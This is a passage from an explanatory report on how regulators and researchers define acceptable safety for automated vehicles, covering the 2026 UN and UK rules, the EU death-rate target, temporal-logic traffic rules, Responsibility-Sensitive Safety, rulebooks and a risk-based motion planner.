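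The usual reply is that extra conditions delay a net saving of lives. Koopman and Widen associate this reply with a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that companies should deploy the technology once it is 10% safer than human drivers. In the example above, the system would save 30 lives a year at full scale, so conditions that delay the whole rollout by two years would lead to about 60 more deaths. The people who would die because of the delay have as strong a claim to protection as the pedestrians whom the conditions protect.

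The strength of this reply depends on what the conditions delay. If they only hold up a small pilot and the company catches up later, the loss is tiny, because a fleet that carries 1% of the traffic would save about 0.3 lives a year. The reply also depends on the saving being real, which is most uncertain at launch, when companies most often want to use the argument. It seems persuasive against a condition that blocks a vehicle with a well-established record. It is much weaker against a condition that requires a cheap fix for a known defect, such as rolling through stop signs, because the fix hardly delays anything.

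Koopman and Widen concede that limiting risk transfer may reduce the technology's total benefit. But they expect the public to reject vehicles that harm vulnerable people or make obvious mistakes, and this rejection would also delay the benefits. They cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people found an automated driving system tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times as safe.

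### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The regulations that the United Nations vehicle forum approved on 24 June 2026 combine two of these tests. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the regulations' central principle is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

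The two regulations exist because countries belong to two treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start a process for bringing some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that decides it can't do so has to explain why in writing. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals.

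According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026.

Neither test has a required number. The regulation describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", and the UN's experts have worked on a guidance document that explains how to use it. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes one amendment that lets manufacturers choose their own approach and explain it. They can compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver, compare its behaviour with good driving, or combine methods, and the guidance does not favour any approach. This accommodates very different vehicles and countries, but a manufacturer might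 choose the method that its vehicle is most likely to pass.

#### Ordinary traffic, sudden danger and faults

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. Roughly, these are ordinary traffic, a sudden danger such as a car cutting in, and a fault in the vehicle or its driving system.

In ordinary traffic, the vehicle has to obey traffic law and avoid "unreasonable disruption" of other road users. "Unreasonable" needs interpretation because nearly every vehicle makes others slow down at some point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026. Under the proposed wording, an automated driving system (ADS) may join a motorway from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though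 other drivers must adapt their speed.

These examples protect normal driving from an overly literal reading, but they don't settle the difficult cases. A taxi that waits ten seconds for a gap in traffic is behaving normally, while one that waits five minutes because it requires an enormous gap is probably disrupting traffic unreasonably. An authority has to decide at what point between the two a wait becomes unreasonable. The examples also cover only one vehicle at a time, so they don't establish what to do when a whole fleet stops at once.

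The requirements listed in the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) include avoiding "safety-relevant objects" when there is a danger of collision and performing safe fallback manoeuvres. Comparing the vehicle with a competent driver does not settle whether to protect the person in front or the person behind, because two competent drivers might choose differently.

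The rules distinguish between two kinds of driving feature for faults and other cases where the ADS can't continue. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes one kind that can ask a person in the vehicle to take over and another that never relies on such a person. If nobody responds to the first kind, it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition by itself. In September 2026, Britain raised unresolved questions about this condition that affect anyone lying under or in front of a stopped car, including how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards.

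#### Evidence before and after approval

A manufacturer supports its claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Bennett Jones describes the evidence as simulation, closed-track tests and real-world driving across the ODD. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, makes decisions and controls changes throughout the life of the ADS. The obligations extend to suppliers and software developers, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by buying its driving software.

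Japan's co-chair of the expert group told the forum that the regulations rely more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a system that may face millions of different situations, because a manufacturer could train its vehicle to pass a short list of tests. It also depends heavily on the skill of the people who assess the safety case.

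After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report certain events. SAE International suggested guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on when a problem in service amounts to an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would analyse how often the problem occurs and how severe it is, and the problem would count if these present "an unreasonable risk" within the ODD. This test is circular, and it doesn't set how frequent or severe a problem must be before a manufacturer has to act.

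The UN working party on automated vehicles submitted a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's session that month. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the three driving situations, the safety case, the management system and monitoring after deployment. It is meant to make authorities and manufacturers in different countries apply the two regulations the same way.

Experts are already discussing amendments to the regulations. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan could cover the earlier example of 300 taxis losing their connection at once.

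### The European Union's death rate

Four years before the UN vote, the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which sets detailed rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation also requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use, and it sets criteria for checking the manufacturer's safety concept. Unlike the UN standard, it includes an indicative death rate, usually quoted as one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour).

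At an average of 30 miles per hour, the European figure of one death in ten million hours equals one death in 300 million miles. That is about a quarter of the US rate and about two thirds of the UK rate, based on the per-mile figures from Koopman and Widen. But a vehicle that averages 15 miles per hour in a city covers only 150 million miles in the same time. It could meet the European figure and still have a higher death rate per mile than British traffic as a whole, although the British rate includes motorways and country roads.

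The rate also permits more deaths as the fleet grows. If 10,000 vehicles each operate for 5,000 hours a year, they drive 50 million hours, and the rate allows five deaths. It doesn't distinguish between five passengers and five pedestrians, so it doesn't show whether risk has shifted from one group to the other. Its main advantage is that outsiders can eventually compare it with the actual death rate, which is much harder with a phrase such as "unreasonable risk".

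### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, and ministers must have particular regard to it when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The statement's two aims are that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain be safer with them than without them.

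An automated driving system (ADS) can make roads safer without being as safe as a careful driver, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that over some distance average drivers injure ten people, careful drivers injure six and an ADS injures eight. Replacing average drivers with this ADS makes roads safer, even though it is worse than a careful driver. Another ADS that injures six people matches a careful driver, but it makes roads more dangerous if it mainly replaces bus journeys that would have injured two.

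The UK government opened a consultation on a draft statement on 17 June 2026. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
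8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
10. take account of the place where they operate.

Most of these describe how a vehicle should behave, because respondents to an earlier call for evidence mostly described good driving this way. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to make roads safer. That is plausible but not certain, since the same consultation warns that automated vehicles may introduce risks that human drivers don't. For example, a car could keep a good distance, signal correctly and obey every speed limit for months, and then mistake a person for a road sign.

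The sixth principle, on risk transfer, includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Elsewhere the consultation takes a stricter position, that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. If pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 21 while total deaths fell from 100 to 60, the system would fail the strict version, but a minister might well find the increase proportionate. The system in the earlier example, where pedestrian deaths rise by half, would be difficult to defend under either version.

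The eighth principle partly covers blocked ambulances, which a conventional hazard analysis may miss. Its explanation mentions detecting and responding to instructions from emergency services, but a taxi that has stopped in a narrow street after losing its connection may never receive any. The wording would be more useful if it also covered staying out of emergency vehicles' way.

#### What the draft leaves out

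Respondents proposed several other principles. The government thought it unnecessary to state that a vehicle must drive without human monitoring, because the rest of the statement already implies this. It left several topics to other parts of the regulatory system: cyber resilience, explainability (the ability to explain why the vehicle acted as it did), seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and sharing lessons from incidents. For example, a condition of authorisation can require a company to keep its software up to date.

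The statement also excludes the handover of control back to a person, because the legal test concerns whether the vehicle can drive itself. This exclusion makes legal sense, but a crash two seconds after a handover may result from the ADS issuing a takeover request too late.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. A hundred vehicles that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover five million miles, over which British drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths, so a year without a death would be almost no evidence that the fleet is safer. Collision rates also vary between types of road, local police data are sometimes unreliable, and crash statistics arrive only after the minister has made the decision. These are good reasons not to use a target for the first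 authorisations, but they are weaker for large fleets later, when the annual report that the Act requires could include performance against a target.

#### What the public thought

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

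For the current draft, the Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three locations, where members of the public discussed the phrase "careful and competent". The UK government reports moderate support. Participants were more accepting once they understood that the standard was higher than that of the average driver, but they often found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

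Six workshops can show how people reason about the standard but not how many people would accept it. The results support the government's decision to describe behaviours. They give less support to its decision to set the standard no higher than "equivalent to" a careful driver, since a separate survey by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The government's main objections to a higher standard are that nobody has defined one and that extra requirements would delay deployment and its benefits. Koopman and Widen's critics make the same argument about delay.

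### The federal position in the United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for an ADS. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, so a car with ordinary controls can comply regardless of how well its software drives. Regulators can still investigate and seek a recall after problems appear.

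*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July by the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that the agency has started work on performance requirements and is trying to remove regulatory barriers. NHTSA has narrowed its crash-reporting rules to focus on the crashes most likely to need review, and is revising standards that assume a human driver. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) counts 14 final rules on 3 June that removed text the agency considered obsolete.

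A company that wants to sell a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the existing standards. One legal ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. This is close to the French railway test, and because the comparison is of overall safety, a gain for some people can again offset a loss for others. But NHTSA can attach conditions, and since June 2025 it has used operating permissions that it can change as the ADS develops or safety problems emerge. In principle, it could use these to restrict a vehicle that had become more dangerous for pedestrians.

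US support for the UN's Global Technical Regulation 26 has not changed this position, because the regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules. The regulator is updating its guidance and invited comments until 31 July 2027 on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management systems, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company that disagrees with it can still put its vehicles on the road if they meet the equipment standards and state law allows it.

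## Traffic rules and safe distances as formal rules

Britain's draft principles begin with obeying traffic law, and the UN regulations also require it in ordinary traffic. A human driver can follow a law about keeping a safe distance without knowing how many metres that is. An ADS needs a version of the law that its software can check many times a second. It also needs a way to choose which rules to follow when it can't obey them all.

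### From a traffic law to a formula

German law requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned this and other motorway rules into formulas. They first collected the relevant laws, court decisions and legal advice, then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined each rule's terms, such as "in the same lane", as conditions on measured positions and speeds. Finally, they combined these conditions using temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times.

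Their distance rule requires the car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the car has three seconds to restore it. With the names shortened, the formula is:

G( SameLane ∧ InFront ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( CutIn ∧ P(¬CutIn) ) ⇒ SafeDistance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and ⇒ "implies". O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A vehicle that is cutting in now but wasn't at the previous moment has just started to cut in, so the formula suspends the distance requirement for three seconds after a cut-in starts.

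The length of this exemption affects who bears the risk. Suppose a cut-in leaves the gap 12 metres too short, and the other vehicle holds its speed. Restoring the gap takes steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² over three seconds, or about 0.7 m/s² over six. A longer exemption reduces the risk to traffic behind but leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front for longer.

SafeDistance requires a separate formula, for which Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², and that the vehicle ahead can brake at 10.5 m/s². If both are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the required gap is only about 7 metres.

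They tested the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so these percentages would probably be lower over a whole journey. Either many drivers break the law within seconds, or the formulas are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it. An automated car that obeyed the formulas would behave differently from much of the traffic around it.

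A formula can also differ from the sentence it translates. Another of the rules prohibits unnecessary braking. Its plain-language version mentions an "obstacle" ahead, but the formula covers only vehicles. Under the formula, a car breaks the rule if it brakes hard for a stranded motorist on an otherwise empty motorway. A lawyer who approved the plain-language version could easily miss this.

The notation limits which rules engineers can express. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) states rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which handles the order of events. But *TR2MTL* (2024) points out that this logic is unsuitable for durations, such as the three seconds after a cut-in. The distance rule uses metric temporal logic, which adds time limits.

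Rules for city streets need many more terms. A rule about stopping for a school bus, for example, needs a condition for whether children are getting on or off. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the method to German intersections, with and without traffic lights. TR2MTL uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, which could save a lot of manual work, though someone still has to check the translations.

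Recent work goes beyond translating one rule at a time. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives scenario-specific requirements from traffic law, and *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combines space and time in one logic. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), covers the use of such rules throughout the driving system. Engineers can also run a learned policy's decisions through a checker, as *SanDRA* (2025) does with a language model's driving decisions.

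### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on the duty of care, the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a developer of driving automation, and doubted that anyone could prove a car safe by driving it. They calculated that demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They designed RSS so that engineers could instead prove that a car's decisions comply with the model.

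RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave enough room when you move in front of someone.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the model imagines the worst case that it considers reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes time to respond and may even be accelerating until it does. The minimum gap between them is

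d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)).

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at up to a while responding, then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at up to B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

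If the gap falls below d, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than B.

The model also sets a minimum sideways gap. A situation is dangerous only if the sideways and lengthwise gaps are both too small, and the response depends on which one became unsafe last. A car that was safely alongside another but drifts towards it has to stop drifting, while a car that gets too close from behind has to brake. At junctions, the model gives one route priority, but a car with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance.

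The proof that a car following these rules never hits the one in front works by induction. When the gap is about to become unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response. The car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. If every road user follows the full set of rules, no collisions occur in the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify the model for movement along the road.

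### How the assumptions divide the risk

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap depends heavily on how much braking the rear car can guarantee:

- b = 4 m/s²: 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m
- b = 6 m/s²: 10 + 0.25 + 36.8 − 25 = 22.0 m

The proof holds for both as long as the assumptions are true. If the designers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s² but it can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a gap of 22 metres is too short, and in the worst case the car hits the stopped vehicle ahead at about 44 km/h.

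Assuming weaker braking prevents that crash but requires longer gaps. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane with 40-metre gaps carries about 1,600 cars an hour, compared with about 2,700 for 22-metre gaps. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a long gap, and each cut-in can force the car to brake. However, b is also the minimum strength of that braking. Once its gap becomes unsafe, a car with b = 6 m/s² has to brake harder than one with a lower b, which is more dangerous for the driver behind.

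The gap also depends on B, the front car's assumed maximum braking rate. Raising B from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 5 metres. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally.

B also limits how hard the car may brake for a pedestrian. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 9 m/s², which would stop it just short of someone in the road. If B is 8 m/s², the rules limit the car to 8 m/s² and it hits the person at about 17 km/h. The limit protects following drivers, who have left only enough room for a car that brakes at B, but it endangers the pedestrian in this case and applies even if nobody is following.

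Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, which could differ between automated and human drivers and between dry and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving and permitting assertive driving, and argues that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

### Crashes that a blameless car could have prevented

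RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing a crash. The car can still be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other vehicles from hitting it. Crashes that the car could have prevented, even though it wasn't to blame, are more troubling.

In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, and it isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. But a careful driver would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child or obviously drunk. As with the parked vans earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h can prevent the collision.

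A child hidden behind a parked car raises a similar problem. RSS requires the car to allow for hidden road users, but only those moving at reasonable speeds. Suppose a child would come into view 2 metres from the car's path, and the car must be able to stop before the child reaches it. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car may drive at up to about 38 km/h if the child is assumed to move no faster than 1 m/s. The car's maximum speed falls to about 13 km/h if the child could move at 2 m/s, and at 4 m/s the car can't move at all. Whoever sets the child's assumed maximum speed therefore decides how much of the risk from running children the car may ignore.

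In another example, a car follows a second car on a motorway at a safe distance. The second car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, which the first car then hits. Under RSS, nobody is clearly responsible, because the following car was entitled to assume that the one ahead would respond properly to obstacles. The following car could have prevented the crash by always leaving enough room to stop. But a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, not counting response time, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that people commonly drive much closer than this.

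They address preventable crashes with a duty to avoid a crash without causing another. If the situation is dangerous and another road user fails to respond properly, the car must predict that road user's path from their current speed and acceleration, then look for a way to brake, swerve or both that avoids the collision and ends in a safe situation. The manoeuvre must stay within set limits on acceleration and must not break the car's duties to anyone else. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must take it.

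This duty applies when a driver drifts into the car's lane and the next lane is empty. It does not make the car slow down for the drunk pedestrian at the kerb, because it begins only once the situation is dangerous. It also does not cover swapping a severe crash for a mild one, such as scraping another car at low speed when that is the only way to avoid a lorry.

A car that follows RSS could therefore fail a comparison with a careful and competent driver, who would have slowed down earlier. It might also do badly if all crashes were counted regardless of fault, as Koopman and Widen propose. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later proposals for swerving, reducing risk in advance and handling uncertain perception. Some motion planners also treat responsibility as one factor among several, so it can influence a decision without determining it.

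### What IEEE 2846 standardises

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. According to IEEE (2022), it applies to the safety-related models inside an ADS, such as RSS. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers have to consider. For example, a developer designing a following distance has to consider how hard the car ahead might brake.

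The standard doesn't require RSS or any other particular model. IEEE's working group says the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on deciding which assumptions apply, updating them as a scenario develops and finding suitable values for them. Developers justify their own values against the performance they want to achieve, so two companies could both follow the guidance and keep different distances. IEEE has also prepared an amendment, 2846a-2025, to the main standard.

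### Rulebooks

RSS does not rank a driver's other obligations, such as staying in lane or making progress. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for ranking them, developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means that the car complied, and larger numbers mean worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to people. When a car can't comply with a rule, it can use these numbers to limit the violation.

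A rulebook is a set of these rules with a partial order of priority, so some rules outrank others but some pairs may be unranked. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the order ranks every pair of rules, the planner compares the paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

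Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The car should leave 1.5 metres when passing, but its lane has room for only 0.7. The oncoming lane is clear, so none of the car's paths leads to a collision.

| Path | Shortfall in clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 40 s |
| Pass within the lane | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
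| Cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first. If both clearance and lane keeping outrank delay, the car stays behind the cyclist while the line is solid. If the order is clearance, delay and then lane keeping, the car crosses the line to pass. It still waits when an oncoming vehicle makes crossing dangerous, because delay ranks below clearance. The second order seems the most sensible here, although it lets the car break a traffic rule to save time. A developer who dislikes that could instead write an exception for cyclists into the lane rule.

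Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with a stationary vehicle. They ranked getting past it above both clearance and lane keeping. The car crossed the line when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and squeezed past within its lane when the order was reversed. Putting progress first makes sense for a parked vehicle, which may never move. With a cyclist, the same priority would make the car squeeze past whenever oncoming traffic prevented it from crossing the line.

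If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, it permits both ways of passing and the manufacturer can choose. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful for minor matters, but they want national or global rules to settle priorities about safety and liability after public debate. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

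Another of their experiments shows that ranking collisions by fault can protect the company from blame but make a crash more severe. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and can't avoid hitting one of them. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

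### Strict priority and weighted sums

The main alternative to strict priority is to multiply each violation by a weight and add the results. Suppose the weights in the cyclist example are 20 per metre of missing clearance, 5 per metre over the line and 0.2 per second of delay. Staying behind then has a total penalty of 8, passing within the lane 16 and crossing the line 4, so the car crosses the line.

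If oncoming traffic prevents that, the car waits until the expected delay exceeds 80 seconds. The penalty for waiting is then more than 16, so the car squeezes past the cyclist. If clearance were ranked strictly above delay, no delay would justify squeezing past.

Under strict priority, even a tiny violation of a higher-ranked rule outweighs any violation of a lower-ranked one. If clearance outranks delay and the car must leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, it will stay behind the cyclist indefinitely when the widest gap available is 1.49 metres. If delay outranks lane keeping, the car will cross a solid line to save one second. Censi and colleagues allow a compromise in which the planner uses weighted sums among rules of equal rank but keeps strict priority between ranks.

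Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, favour strict priority among rules. They object to weighting the rules because good weights depend on the scenario, people easily misinterpret them, and they often need rescaling when rules use different units. But strict priority is harder to compute, because the usual method solves a separate optimisation problem for each rule.

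With continuous measurements, no set of weights, however large, reproduces strict priority in every case. If a metre of clearance counts as much as a million seconds of delay, a shortfall of a thousandth of a millimetre still counts for less than a two-second delay.

Halder and colleagues therefore divide each violation into a limited number of levels and combine the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. They use binary digits. In a decimal version, the digits could represent collision, clearance, delay and lane keeping, in that order, with one level for every 10 centimetres or 10 seconds. Staying behind the cyclist then scores 0040, passing within the lane scores 0800 and crossing the line scores 0008. The planner can pick the lowest number. In numerical experiments that included complex driving scenarios, Halder and colleagues found that the method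 let a planner built to minimise a single score follow strict priorities.

The levels also make the priorities less strict. If the planner rounds the shortfall down to the nearest 10 centimetres, a gap of 1.45 metres counts as the full 1.5, and the car no longer waits behind the cyclist to avoid a shortfall of one centimetre. But the size of the levels then determines how close to the cyclist the car may pass.

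## How a motion planner weighs one person's risk against another's

A rule that requires 1.5 metres of clearance from cyclists protects them but doesn't account for the risk to anyone else. When a car is driving between a lorry and a cyclist, moving away from the lorry endangers the cyclist, and moving away from the cyclist endangers the car's own passengers, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Some motion planners estimate the risk to each person on every path the car could take. They then compare the paths using a formula, which determines how much one person's risk may increase to reduce another's.

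Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp describe such a planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They tested this research prototype in simulation, and its formulas and code are public.

### From candidate paths to a chosen path

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds by varying how far the car moves sideways and how fast it is going at the end. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.
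2. It sorts the paths into four groups: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding a limit on risk, and valid.
3. It scores the paths in the best group that contains any.
4. It picks the path with the lowest score, and the car follows this path until the next round.

Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports that looking more than two seconds ahead brought no significant improvement, but that with a one-second horizon the planner could no longer properly assess the risks of overtaking. However, a car at 50 km/h covers only 28 metres in two seconds, and overtaking a cyclist often takes longer, so the car may start to overtake before the planner has assessed the whole manoeuvre.

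Evaluating more paths also takes more time. On one core of a laptop processor, the prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per path, so 100 paths would take 270 milliseconds, but a new plan is due every 100 milliseconds. Calculating risk and responsibility takes up more than half of the computing time. Faster hardware that evaluates many paths at once should reduce the total considerably.

### The probability of a collision

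A neural network predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second. It uses their recent movement, the movement of others nearby and the layout of the road. It outputs a most likely position and a two-dimensional bell curve around it. The collision probability p is the share of this curve that overlaps the car's planned position, after allowing for the size of the car and the other road user.

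This probability covers only uncertainty about how other people will move, not the chance that the sensors have misjudged someone's position or missed them. A pedestrian whom the car hasn't detected therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk of any path. The bell curves also extend into places that a vehicle can't reach, such as the far side of a wall. Geisslinger notes that this makes the planner underestimate the probability of collisions on the road.

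Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same network in a later planner. They found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first few moments. When a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, they used a simple extrapolation of the road user's current speed and turn instead. Errors like these affect who bears the risk. If the network estimates half the true probability that a cyclist will swerve into the car's path, the cyclist's estimated risk is also halved and the car may pass closer.

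### The harm from a collision

The planner estimates harm from delta-v, the change in a person's velocity during the collision. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the formula is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives their speed relative to each other. The fraction gives the lighter road user the larger share of the change.

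Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist, who is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Their relative speed is 35 km/h, and the collision changes the cyclist's velocity by 33 km/h and the car's by only 2 km/h. If the car instead hits a 12-tonne lorry head-on, with both travelling at 50 km/h, the car's velocity changes by 89 km/h and the lorry's by 11 km/h.

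An S-shaped logistic curve converts delta-v into harm H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

H is the probability of an injury rated MAIS3+, meaning serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to crash data from the US road safety regulator, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. At the same delta-v, the curve for pedestrians and cyclists gives a higher probability. The coefficient c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

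With invented coefficients of c₀ = 4, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0, the probability of serious injury is 12% at a delta-v of 20 km/h, 33% at 33 km/h and 73% at 50 km/h. It is still 1.8% at a delta-v of zero, where nobody should be hurt. Geisslinger acknowledges this flaw in the curve but doesn't expect it to matter.

In the crash data, impacts on the driver's side caused more injuries than impacts on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner using the raw figures would treat an impact on the passenger's side as less harmful, even with someone sitting there. The researchers removed this bias by giving both sides the same values.

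Risk is then R = p × H, the probability that the person suffers a serious injury in a collision with the car. If p is 1 in 1,000 and H is 0.5, the risk is 1 in 2,000. The planner calculates this for each moment of a path and keeps only the highest value, because the risks at successive moments aren't independent. A path therefore gets the same value whether it exposes a cyclist to that risk for a second or a tenth of a second.

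#### What the harm estimate leaves out

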